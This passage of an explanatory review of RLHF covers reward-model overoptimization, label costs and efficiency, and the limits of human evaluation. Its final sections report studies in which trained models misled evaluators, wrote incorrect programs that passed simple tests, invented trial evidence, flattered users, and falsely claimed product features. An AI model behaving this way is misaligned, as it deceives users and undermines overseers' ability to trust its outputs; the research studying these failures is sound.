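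Stiennon and colleagues kept their labels up to date by collecting comparisons in batches, a process they call "offline". According to their records, they added about 17,600 comparisons between the third version of the reward model and the fourth and final one. About 12,100 of these included at least one summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning against the third version. Those summaries were the most likely to contain anything that version had overrated.

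### Training a summarizer too far

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of training a policy too hard against one reward model. They trained policies against the third version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, which limits how far a policy can move from the supervised model. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written references.

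With a strong penalty, training improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, people's preference for them fell short of what the reward model predicted, and then declined. Eventually, the reward model became anti-correlated with human preference, meaning that policies with higher predicted scores produced summaries that people liked less.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes sample summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. One about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". The others follow much the same template: they accuse someone of stubborn behavior, mention a rejected compromise followed by three question marks, complain of negative effects, and usually end by begging for help. They still convey the rough gist of the post. The plea for help may exaggerate a known bias, since the smaller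 of the two final reward models also overrated summaries that ended by asking for advice.

A divergence of 250 nats is very large. Over a 48-token summary, it averages 5.2 nats per token, so the policy typically makes each token it writes about 180 times as likely as the supervised model does. The study's final policies were only 14 and 18 nats from their supervised models. The final reward models had also learned from labeled summaries by a policy 19 nats away, so their training data covered policies about as far from the supervised model as the final ones.

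The strength of the penalty controls this distance only indirectly. Lowering β from 0.07 to 0.05 doubled the divergence, as the table below shows. All the policies in the table used the third reward model, either for training or for selection.

| Policy | KL divergence from the supervised model, in nats |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 1.2 |
| Best of 64 | 3.2 |
| Best of 512 | 5.2 |
| PPO, β = 0.10 | 3.8 |
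| PPO, β = 0.07 | 9.4 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 19.0 |

### Best-of-*N* sampling

The first three rows of the table come from best-of-*N* sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of *N* answers from the supervised model and needs no policy training. It is a convenient way to test a reward model, because only the order of the scores matters and no reinforcement learning settings can affect the result. It also has a known KL divergence, which Stiennon and colleagues give as

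KL = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

They don't derive the formula, but the derivation is short. Let *u* be the fraction of the supervised model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For an answer to win among *N*, the other *N* − 1 all have to score lower, which happens with probability *u*<sup>*N*−1</sup>. Any of the *N* answers could be the winner, so selection makes an answer with rank *u* more likely by the factor

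π/ρ = *N* *u*<sup>*N*−1</sup>

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers:

KL = ln *N* + (*N* − 1) E[ln *u*]

Among winners, *u* has the density *N* *u*<sup>*N*−1</sup>. Integration by parts gives the average of its logarithm:

E[ln *u*] = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *N* *u*<sup>*N*−1</sup> ln *u* d*u* = −1/*N*

Substituting this gives the formula. For *N* = 64, ln 64 is 4.16 and 63/64 is 0.98, so the divergence is about 3.2 nats. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. If the model can produce the same answer twice, the true divergence is somewhat smaller.

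Best-of-*N* can't move far from the supervised model because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, and reaching 18 nats would take nearly 180 million. Best-of-*N* is therefore a mild form of optimization, but it can still over-optimize a poor measure. Stiennon and colleagues tried values of *N* up to 2,048 and found that quality peaked at a smaller *N*, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by their reward models.

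They also found that best-of-*N* and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when their average predicted reward was the same, but the PPO policies had a much larger KL divergence from the supervised model. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

### Scaling laws for overoptimization

The 2020 test produced one curve for one reward model. Repeating it for many reward models would have required very many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those. They then optimized policies against the proxies and measured the policies'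 gold scores.

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in gold score followed these formulas:

Best-of-*N*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

α describes the initial gain and β how quickly overoptimization reduces it (β here isn't the strength of the KL penalty). Both depend on the reward model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-*N*. The improvement is 0.8 at 1 nat, peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, and returns to zero at 25 nats. In general, best-of-*N* loses all its gains at four times the divergence at which they peak. With the formula for reinforcement learning, the multiple is about 7.4.

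Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using data with *N* up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results for *N* up to 60,000.

Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved results, but training on the same labels four times instead of once didn't. The threshold applies to a broad mix of instructions, so it doesn't conflict with the 2019 result that 2,500 labels were enough to make fiction more cheerful.

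Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did no more for the gold score, their stand-in for the true reward, than stopping training early, but they caution that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy from moving too far from its starting point, but it doesn't make the reward model more reliable at a given distance.

They also distinguished two reasons why a high predicted score can be misleading. The first is random error. Suppose the predicted score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high predicted score then partly selects for lucky noise, and the share of the predicted gain that is real is

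Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. This kind of error makes the improvement smaller than predicted but can't make the answers worse. The gold score eventually fell, so there must have been another cause. Gao and colleagues think it was mainly distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

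The formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that it rose and then fell in the same way. A simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weak. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

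### How the limit depends on the number of labels

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of *K*, they find that the best possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

The argument makes the simplifying assumption that every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the highest-quality answer among those compared. The expected maximum of *n* normally distributed values grows only as √(2 ln *n*), so each further improvement takes many more labels. If *K* is smaller than ln *M*, the policy can't move far enough to use all the information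 in the labels, while a *K* above ln *M* brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold score depends on *M*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-*N* could reach with up to 8,192 samples. A function of √(log *M*) with two fitted constants explained 95% to 99% of the variation in most settings. A function of log *M* fitted almost as well, and slightly better for their smallest reward model when the labels contained errors. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse.

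Under the simple formula, increasing the number of labels from 5,000 to 60,000 raises the possible improvement by only about 14%, provided the KL limit rises too. The real figure would depend on the fitted constants. This is consistent with the 2019 results on style tasks, where four times as many labels made no clear difference.

The theory assumes offline collection, where someone chooses all the pairs in advance without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when new comparisons depend on earlier results, as in online and batched collection. They also haven't tested the formula with human labels or reinforcement learning.

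### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Because new labels are expensive, some recent work reuses old ones as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with more weight on comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. They assume that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training can only find the best approximation for the answers in its training data. Once the policy writes different answers, a different approximation would be best. Even unlimited labels on the old answers and unlimited policy training may therefore not produce the best policy.

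As an extreme example, suppose a reward model can measure only length, and people prefer longer summaries up to 40 tokens but shorter ones beyond that. If all the labeled summaries have fewer than 40 tokens, the model correctly learns to reward length. When the policy starts writing 60-token summaries, that rule is wrong, and more labels on short summaries wouldn't correct it. Giving more weight to long summaries in the old data could help, but only if the data contained some.

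*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes another approach, called DIAL, which continually adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers during PPO training, while the preference labels still come from the older data. In the paper's experiments, this sped up training and led to a higher true reward than leaving the reward model fixed. Such methods can make old judgments apply to a wider range of answers, but they can't show what people think of kinds of answers nobody has judged.

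### Whether continued labeling solves the problem

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what repeated rounds of labeling could achieve. Suppose a policy moves a total distance *d* in *k* equal steps, with a newly trained reward model for each step. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total improvement is

*k* × (*d*/*k*)[α − β ln(*d*/*k*)] = *d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*)

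Compared with a single round, relabeling over *k* rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the reward. This reduces the loss from distribution shift, which β mostly measures, but leaves α unchanged, so the reward lost to random error remains. At a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from 10 rounds to 20 helps as much as going from 1 to 2.

This is a calculation rather than an experimental result. Taken literally, the formula would allow unlimited improvement, because with *k* rounds the best distance and the highest reward are both *k* times as large. Gao and colleagues accept that it must fail beyond some number of rounds, but they didn't measure where.

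The Atari results are the best evidence that continued labeling works in practice, but they also show that it corrects an exploit only after the exploit appears in the agent's behavior and then in the clips that someone compares. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random, which makes rare exploits easy to miss. If an exploit appears in 1% of clips, a batch of 100 pairs has a 13% chance of missing it. If it appears in 0.1% of clips, the chance is 82%. A rare exploit does little harm to a game score, but it could matter much more in a task where a single failure is serious.

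Correcting an exploit also requires a better output to compare it with. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* warns that errors in the reward model can accumulate and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied answers. If every summary follows the same bad template, a labeler can choose only the least bad version of it. Stiennon and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing summaries from many sources.

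Showing labelers an exploit next to a better alternative helps only if they prefer the alternative. The synthetic oracle always did because it knew the true score, but people may not, especially if the policy's output only looks right. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want as a second source of overoptimization, which their experiments don't measure. The 2019 summarization policy learned to copy when trained on online labels, which shows that continued labeling can even widen this gap.

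## Counting what the labels cost and what they bought

Continued labeling keeps a reward model accurate, but every round takes more human time. Label efficiency is the performance gained per unit of human judgment. The studies from 2017 to 2020 counted labels, hours, money and the share of the agent's experience that people had judged. Other possible measures are the bits of information in the labels and what people could have achieved by spending the same hours on something else.

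Which study seems to have used the least human feedback depends on the unit. In the table below, a choice between two options counts as at most one bit and a choice among four as at most two, ignoring ties.

| Experiment | Labels | Most information, in bits | Labeler hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2017 | 5,500 | 5,500 | About 5 |
| Atari, 2018 | 6,800 | 6,800 | About 9 |
| Text style, 2019 | 5,000 | 10,000 | – |
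| Summaries, 2019 | 60,000 | 120,000 | – |
| Summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | 64,832 | Thousands |

The style tasks used the fewest labels, but their labels could carry more information than those in either Atari experiment. The 2020 summaries used fewer than ten times as many labels as a 2018 Atari run but took hundreds of times as many hours.

### Hours and share of experience in Atari

On the full 2018 schedule, an annotator compared 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips. These contain 6,800 × 2 × 25 = 340,000 steps, or 0.68% of the 50 million steps in a run. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person labels 750 pairs an hour, so the work takes about 9 hours.

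Covering every step once would take a million pairs and about 1,333 hours, roughly 147 times as long as the actual labeling. The labeling saved time only by leaving out most of the play. A pair contains 3.3 seconds of play and takes 4.8 seconds to judge, so comparing clips is slower than watching the game at normal speed.

The labelled share of experience is a poor measure of the annotator's work. If the same run lasted 100 million steps, the share would fall to 0.34%, but the annotator would still work for 9 hours. The share is more useful for showing how much of the reward the model has to predict. Ibarz and colleagues note that agents trained on the true score had an advantage because they received a reward at every step. According to the paper, a fair comparison would show those agents the true reward on only 1% of steps, and they would then play very badly, though it doesn't report the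 scores. An agent with a reward model also receives a predicted reward on the other 99% of steps.

### Three figures for the 2017 saving

Christiano and colleagues wrote in their preprint's abstract that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In the abstract on the NeurIPS website, they put the share at about 0.1%. In the paper's discussion section, they estimated that learning a reward model had reduced human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude, or to about 0.1% of what it would otherwise have been.

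The figure of less than 1% fits the benchmark games. There, 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of 50 million.

The source of the 0.1% figure is less clear. It may come from dividing labeled steps by total frames. The agent acts on every fourth frame, so 50 million steps are 200 million frames, and 275,000 labeled steps divided by 200 million frames is 0.14%. The figure might instead describe the robot tasks, where 700 comparisons cover 21,000 to 84,000 steps, depending on the task. That would be 0.1% of a run of 21 to 84 million steps.

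Covering all 50 million Atari steps with pairs of clips would take about 180 times as many comparisons as people made, and judging each step separately would take about 9,100 times as many judgments. Three orders of magnitude is also roughly midway between these two figures on a logarithmic scale.

Training the behaviors that had no reward function required human labels on a larger share of the agent's experience. The 1,300 comparisons for staying level with other cars in Enduro cover 65,000 steps of a 4-million-frame run, which is 1.6% if the paper counts each agent step as a frame and 6.5% if it counts the game's own frames. The 900 comparisons for the backflip show 45 minutes of movement, about 1.1% of the robot's 70 hours of simulated experience. Both shares are above the 1% in the preprint's abstract, although the labeling took only about an hour for each behavior.

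### What a run cost in money

Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $36 for labor and $25 for computing. The labor estimate assumes that 5,000 labels take 5 hours at the US minimum wage. The computing estimate covers one day on a machine with a single GPU, the type of chip usually used to train neural networks, rented at $700 a month. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as labeling.

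Labor accounts for $36 of the $61 cost of a run, so even free labels would leave a cost of $25. The $36 is a low estimate. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per query, so 5,500 labels would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. The estimate also leaves out the practice games, any time contractors spent waiting for new clips, and the researchers' own time.

The conclusion also depends on almost anyone being able to judge the task in a few seconds. If judging it required a specialist who charges $100 an hour, the same 5 hours would cost $500, twenty times as much as the computing.

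Summaries take much longer to judge than game clips. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of labeler hours. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the 64,832 comparisons took at least 111 seconds each on average, more than twenty times as long as an Atari comparison. They also report that training the larger policy by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

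At the 2017 wage and machine price, this comes to at least $14,500 for labor and about $7,500 for computing, together about 360 times the cost of an Atari run. The real costs were probably higher, since the wage was the legal minimum and the hardware price was for an old GPU. The 320 GPU-days also don't include pretraining, supervised training or the reward models.

Computing had therefore become much more expensive too, and the ratio between labeling and computing costs alone would still suggest diminishing returns. But labels now cost enough to limit which experiments the researchers could run. Even with OpenAI's resources, Stiennon and colleagues left out a comparison they considered important because it would have taken too much labeler time.

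### Labels and training episodes for text

In the text studies, a training episode is one complete answer of many tokens, so episodes can't be compared directly with Atari steps. The last column of the table converts episodes to tokens, assuming every answer has the maximum length.

| Experiment | Labels | Training episodes | Episodes per label | Maximum tokens per answer | Tokens per label, at most |
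|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, 2019 | 5,000 | 2,000,000 | 400 | 24 | 9,600 |
| Summaries, 2019 | 60,000 | 2,000,000 | 33 | 75 | 2,500 |
| Summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 48 | 740 |

The 2018 Atari runs had about 7,400 steps per label and the style task had 400 episodes per label, which are similar ratios when both are counted in actions. The 2020 summarization policy needed about ten times as many labels per action as the Atari agents.

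For some of these policies, the share of experience that people judged has no clear meaning. In the offline style experiments, labelers judged none of the answers the policy wrote during training. The reward models for the final 2020 policies also learned only from summaries written by people and earlier models.

The 2019 label counts include all five answers to the 5% of questions that Ziegler and colleagues gave to five people. A hundred questions therefore produced 95 + 25 = 120 labels, and 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 different questions. The counts leave out the answers that the labeling company used to test its workers and the labels it threw away. For a short training run, according to the paper, these extra answers can easily outnumber the labels that the experiment needs, although a company that keeps its good workers can spread the extra work over several tasks. The 5,000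 style labels may therefore have required more than 10,000 answers.

### Information that doesn't help

Counting bits is the most precise way to describe how much a label can tell the reward model. Suppose each question has one right answer among *n* options, all equally likely in advance. If a labeler is right with probability *q* and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, one label carries

*I* = log₂ *n* + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂ [(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1)]

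bits. An Atari annotator who makes mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs supplies 0.53 to 0.71 bits per label, or about 400 to 540 bits an hour. This agrees with Ibarz and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred.

For the summaries, *q* can be estimated from how often two labelers agree. In 2020 they agreed on 72% of pairs, which implies a *q* of about 0.83 and about 0.35 bits per label. In 2019 they agreed on 46% of Reddit questions with four options, which implies a *q* of about 0.65 and about 0.50 bits per label. The 60,000 Reddit labels from 2019 would contain about 30,000 bits, compared with about 22,000 bits in the 64,832 labels from 2020.

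By this measure the 2019 labels were better, but the policy trained on them copied sentences and disappointed the researchers. The formula measures only how consistent labelers are. If many of them follow the same shortcut, their agreement counts as information even though it teaches the policy something the researchers didn't want. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues got at most about 11 bits per labeler hour, but with the extra time, labelers judged what the researchers wanted them to judge.

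### How much of the evidence came from people

Most of these studies' evidence on label counts came from the synthetic oracle. In the main 2018 experiments, Ibarz and colleagues ran three training setups on nine games under four labeling schedules, three times each. The four schedules add up to 13,033 labels, so the oracle gave about 1.06 million labels across all runs. People would have needed about 1,400 hours to give as many. If the two human schedules covered all nine games, people gave 91,800 labels, or 8% of all human and oracle labels combined.

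Synthetic labels are a reasonable way to compare schedules, but they probably understate how many labels people would have to give. In 2017, human labels in Atari often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. At that rate, replacing 6,800 synthetic labels would take about 11,300 human labels and 15 hours instead of 9. The rate also varies by game. Very few synthetic labels were enough for Pong in 2018, while agents trained on human labels improved significantly with more of them.

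The results with human labels in both Atari studies also come from single runs, and it would take several runs at each number of labels to tell a real effect of labeling from chance.

Ziegler and colleagues did vary the number of human labels, but their summarization results don't form a consistent curve.

| The policy trained on 60,000 labels against | Reddit posts | News |
|---|---|---|
| A policy trained on 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
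| A policy trained on 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |

On Reddit posts, the policy trained on the most labels easily beat the one trained on the fewest but lost to the one trained on an intermediate number. On news, it narrowly lost to the one trained on the fewest but beat the intermediate one. Because both results reversed, differences between training runs are a likelier explanation than the number of labels.

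### Demonstrations for the same hours

A low label count doesn't by itself justify collecting comparisons, because people might achieve more by spending the same time on something else, most obviously demonstrating the task.

Ibarz and colleagues came closest to testing this. In an appendix, they plotted each game's score against total human time, including both recording demonstrations and labeling. They concluded that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

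In Q\*bert, the recordings took 84 minutes, and making 1,133 comparisons takes about 90 minutes more. The agent trained on both, with under three hours of human effort, did better than one trained on nine hours of comparisons alone. In Enduro, however, the 47 minutes of recordings made the agent worse.

The plots don't show what would have happened if people had spent all nine hours playing. They also count an hour from an expert game tester the same as an hour from a contractor, and they leave out the time the expert had spent learning the game.

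Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair comparison would have their labelers spend a similar number of hours writing high-quality summaries for the supervised model to imitate, which they called prohibitively expensive. If a careful summary takes ten minutes, 2,000 hours would produce 12,000 of them. That is only a tenth as many as the supervised model already had, but many of those were careless notes by Reddit users. The 2020 results therefore show that human feedback beat imitation of the available summaries, but not that it would beat imitation of the best summaries the same money could have bought.

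The researchers argued for comparisons mainly because they expected them to be more useful on tasks that are harder to demonstrate than summarizing a short Reddit post. When a good demonstration takes great skill or a long time, judging may still be fairly quick.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, later tested demonstrations against comparisons under fixed budgets. They trained language models on 100 to 20,000 examples and varied the split between the two, with more than 1,000 training runs across four tasks. One task was summarizing Reddit posts, with the posters' own summaries as demonstrations and the 2020 labels as comparisons.

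With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, a mix of mostly comparisons with a small share of demonstrations usually worked best. For summaries, 5,000 examples that were one-quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 that were three-quarters demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations was a mistake, especially in mathematics. A model trained only on comparisons often failed to write out its reasoning in the required format. Spending the first 10% of the budget on demonstrations substantially improved performance on math problems.

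These results support the use of comparisons, but they don't quite replace the experiment missing from 2020. Raghavendra and colleagues counted demonstrations and comparisons equally in the budget, although each 2020 comparison had taken trained labelers nearly two minutes or more and the Reddit summaries had been free. Their demonstrations for this task were the same uneven summaries that the 2020 models had imitated. Their models learned from the comparisons through DPO, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judged the summaries.

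They separately varied the relative price of demonstrations and comparisons on mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Most of a large budget was still better spent on comparisons unless demonstrations were much cheaper. The published prices they cite for human work are fairly close, at $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison.

### Attempts to save labels

Ibarz and colleagues had already looked for ways to get more out of each label. Starting the reward model from a network trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games. They also tried to learn from the millions of unlabeled frames, but this made training less stable and saved few labels. Having annotators compare pairs of clips from the expert's play made no difference.

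Pretraining is far more useful for text, and the benefit seems to grow with the size of the model. When Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama models directly on comparisons, those with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all. The 8-billion-parameter model did improve at summarizing and following instructions once it had enough data. Better pretraining can therefore determine whether comparisons work at all, as well as reduce the number of labels needed. No experiment here reliably measures how many labels it saves.

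Choosing the questions more carefully has produced larger measured savings. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, then used an ensemble to estimate each answer's score and how uncertain that estimate was. Its best methods selected pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other.

One of these methods gives each answer a range of plausible scores and selects for comparison the two answers with the largest plausible gap between their scores. If answer A has a predicted score of 2.0, give or take 0.5, and answer B has 0.5, give or take 1.0, the largest plausible gap is 3.0, between 2.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The 2017 ensemble instead selected clips on which its predictions disagreed, which may often have produced pairs too similar to improve the reward model much.

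This approach matched or beat standard ways of choosing pairs while using as little as one sixth of the labeled data. It also consistently beat choosing pairs by uncertainty alone. But a large language model gave all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels the method would save.

A different rule may be best when the aim is to rank answers accurately. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrowed the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar results in chess tournaments. Their method favors pairs whose comparison should provide the most information. It did significantly better than random pairing when labels were few.

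*Efficient Exploration at Scale* claims the largest saving, a tenfold reduction to fewer than 20,000 labels. Those labels were simulated by a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same model scored the final policies, so a policy could do well by learning the quirks of that model's scoring. The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving with a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

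Its saving came partly from better questions and partly from the small positive nudge in its training signal, which prevented a collapse that earlier online methods had suffered after a certain amount of training. Previous work on choosing questions had reported savings of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts.

Another way to save labels is to choose the labelers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that estimate each annotator's reliability to decide whom to ask. Under the formula above, a person who is right 95% of the time supplies 0.71 bits per two-way comparison, nearly four times as much as one who is right 75% of the time. The review cautions that many methods for choosing questions rely on approximations that researchers haven't fully studied for deep networks.

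AI-generated labels reduce the price of each comparison, not the number of comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0011 per comparison by GPT-4o in early 2025, roughly 1/600 of the $0.67 they cite for a human comparison. At these prices, 64,832 comparisons would cost about $43,000 from people and $71 from the model. The GPT-4o price was for comparisons on math problems, so labels for summaries might cost more or less.

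At that price, there is little financial reason to limit the number of labels, and Banerjee and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries suggest that synthetic data can work better than the old human labels. But synthetic labels can still depend on human work. The Gemini-based judge in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* had learned from human feedback, and the 20,000 labels don't include those earlier judgments.

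## Judging what the experiments left untested

The low label counts suggest a larger conclusion, that a modest number of human judgments can direct a system far more capable than the people who give them. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind made this their aim in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they looked for a method that would still work for agents with superhuman performance. They also stressed that success wasn't guaranteed and that they were proposing questions to investigate, not a plan to carry out. The conclusion follows only if five conditions hold:

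1. People can tell good behavior from bad in what they are shown.
2. The outcome that matters appears in the sample they judge.
3. The number of labels doesn't grow quickly as tasks get harder.
4. There is one standard of quality for the labels to express.
5. A reward model trained on one task also works on others, so that new tasks don't each need thousands of labels.

### Telling good behavior from bad

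Leike and colleagues assumed that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They noted an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to write.

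All four studies used tasks that people could judge. They compared game clips in a few seconds and summaries in a few minutes, so the experiments couldn't show what happens when judging is hard. There was an early warning in a 2017 announcement, where OpenAI described a robot that only appeared to grasp an object. OpenAI also wrote that the algorithm could do no better than the evaluator's intuition about which behaviors look correct. More labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because labelers can't favor a grasp over a near miss if the two look identical on the screen.

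Even a summary can be hard to check. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time to look for critical errors in a model's summaries missed more than half of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge an answer that comes with an explanation. A model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

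| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 18.3 points more |

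Training barely improved the accuracy of the model's answers. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading, so evaluators relied heavily on the model's argument.

Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests to check programs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write incorrect programs that passed such tests and were harder to read.

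The experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The policy received an excerpt too short to answer about 87% of the questions. In the programming task, the software truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

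Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason step by step, and supplied the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the full stories and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

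The rerun covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it leaves open how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. When the judge had the story, though, the same kind of training mostly taught the model to answer correctly, which shows how much depends on the judge having the facts.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model explicitly to persuade. It acted as prosecutor in historical London criminal trials, with another model as the juror. Its reward was the increase in the juror's estimated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. When the juror started at 10%, the smallest model tested raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The number of invented pieces of evidence per trial rose from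 about one to more than six.

Honest methods such as logical argument also shifted the juror's opinion, but the reward didn't favor them over dishonest ones. The best compromise combined guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest methods. Training the model to recognize fabrications didn't reliably help. No person judged the arguments, so the result shows what a reward for persuasion encourages but doesn't measure how easily people would be fooled.

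People miss errors even when nobody has trained a system to hide them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Those who missed defects were often highly confident, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it.

At least one failure has also occurred in a product. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Chandna and colleagues caution that misleading behavior in deployed systems has come from training on users' feedback, which differs from the judgments of paid annotators. But in a set of human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic, annotators too tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's beliefs.

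### Outcomes that appear too late to judge

A clip of less than two seconds is too short to show where most decisions lead. In a game, the agent can partly make up for this because it maximizes reward over a long stretch of play. If labelers favor clips in which an explorer picks up a key, the agent can learn through reinforcement learning which earlier moves lead to the key. Leike and colleagues count this among the method's advantages, since users have to judge only outcomes, not the actions that caused them.

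Labelers can only judge an outcome that appears in a clip while they are labeling. The games met this condition because everything of value happened on the screen. In the text studies, labelers judged an answer just by reading it, and nobody checked whether a reader who relied on a summary later made a mistake because of it.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give economic policy as an example of a task whose results take years to appear. Judging a policy by economic growth is possible, but much too slow for training. They warn that if a developer instead trained an agent to maximize something quick to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, the agent might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

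Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, produced a small version of this problem. A chatbot advised simulated customers who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, while the customers could see at most the prices. A larger language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training.

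The researchers calculated each purchase's true value to the customer. Buying nothing counts as 0, and buying a product without the feature counts as −1. Buying a suitable product counts as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so if a customer pays $800 when a suitable product was available for $600, the value is 0.75.

When customers judged the conversation right after it ended, training raised their satisfaction, but the true value fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In a second version, customers judged the conversation only after a simulation showed them whether their purchase met their needs, and satisfaction and true value rose together. The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and course advice, and the chatbot trained on these later judgments also did better in a study with human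 participants.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the first kind of training had changed what the chatbot told customers.

| What the chatbot's information says about the feature | Claims the product has it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

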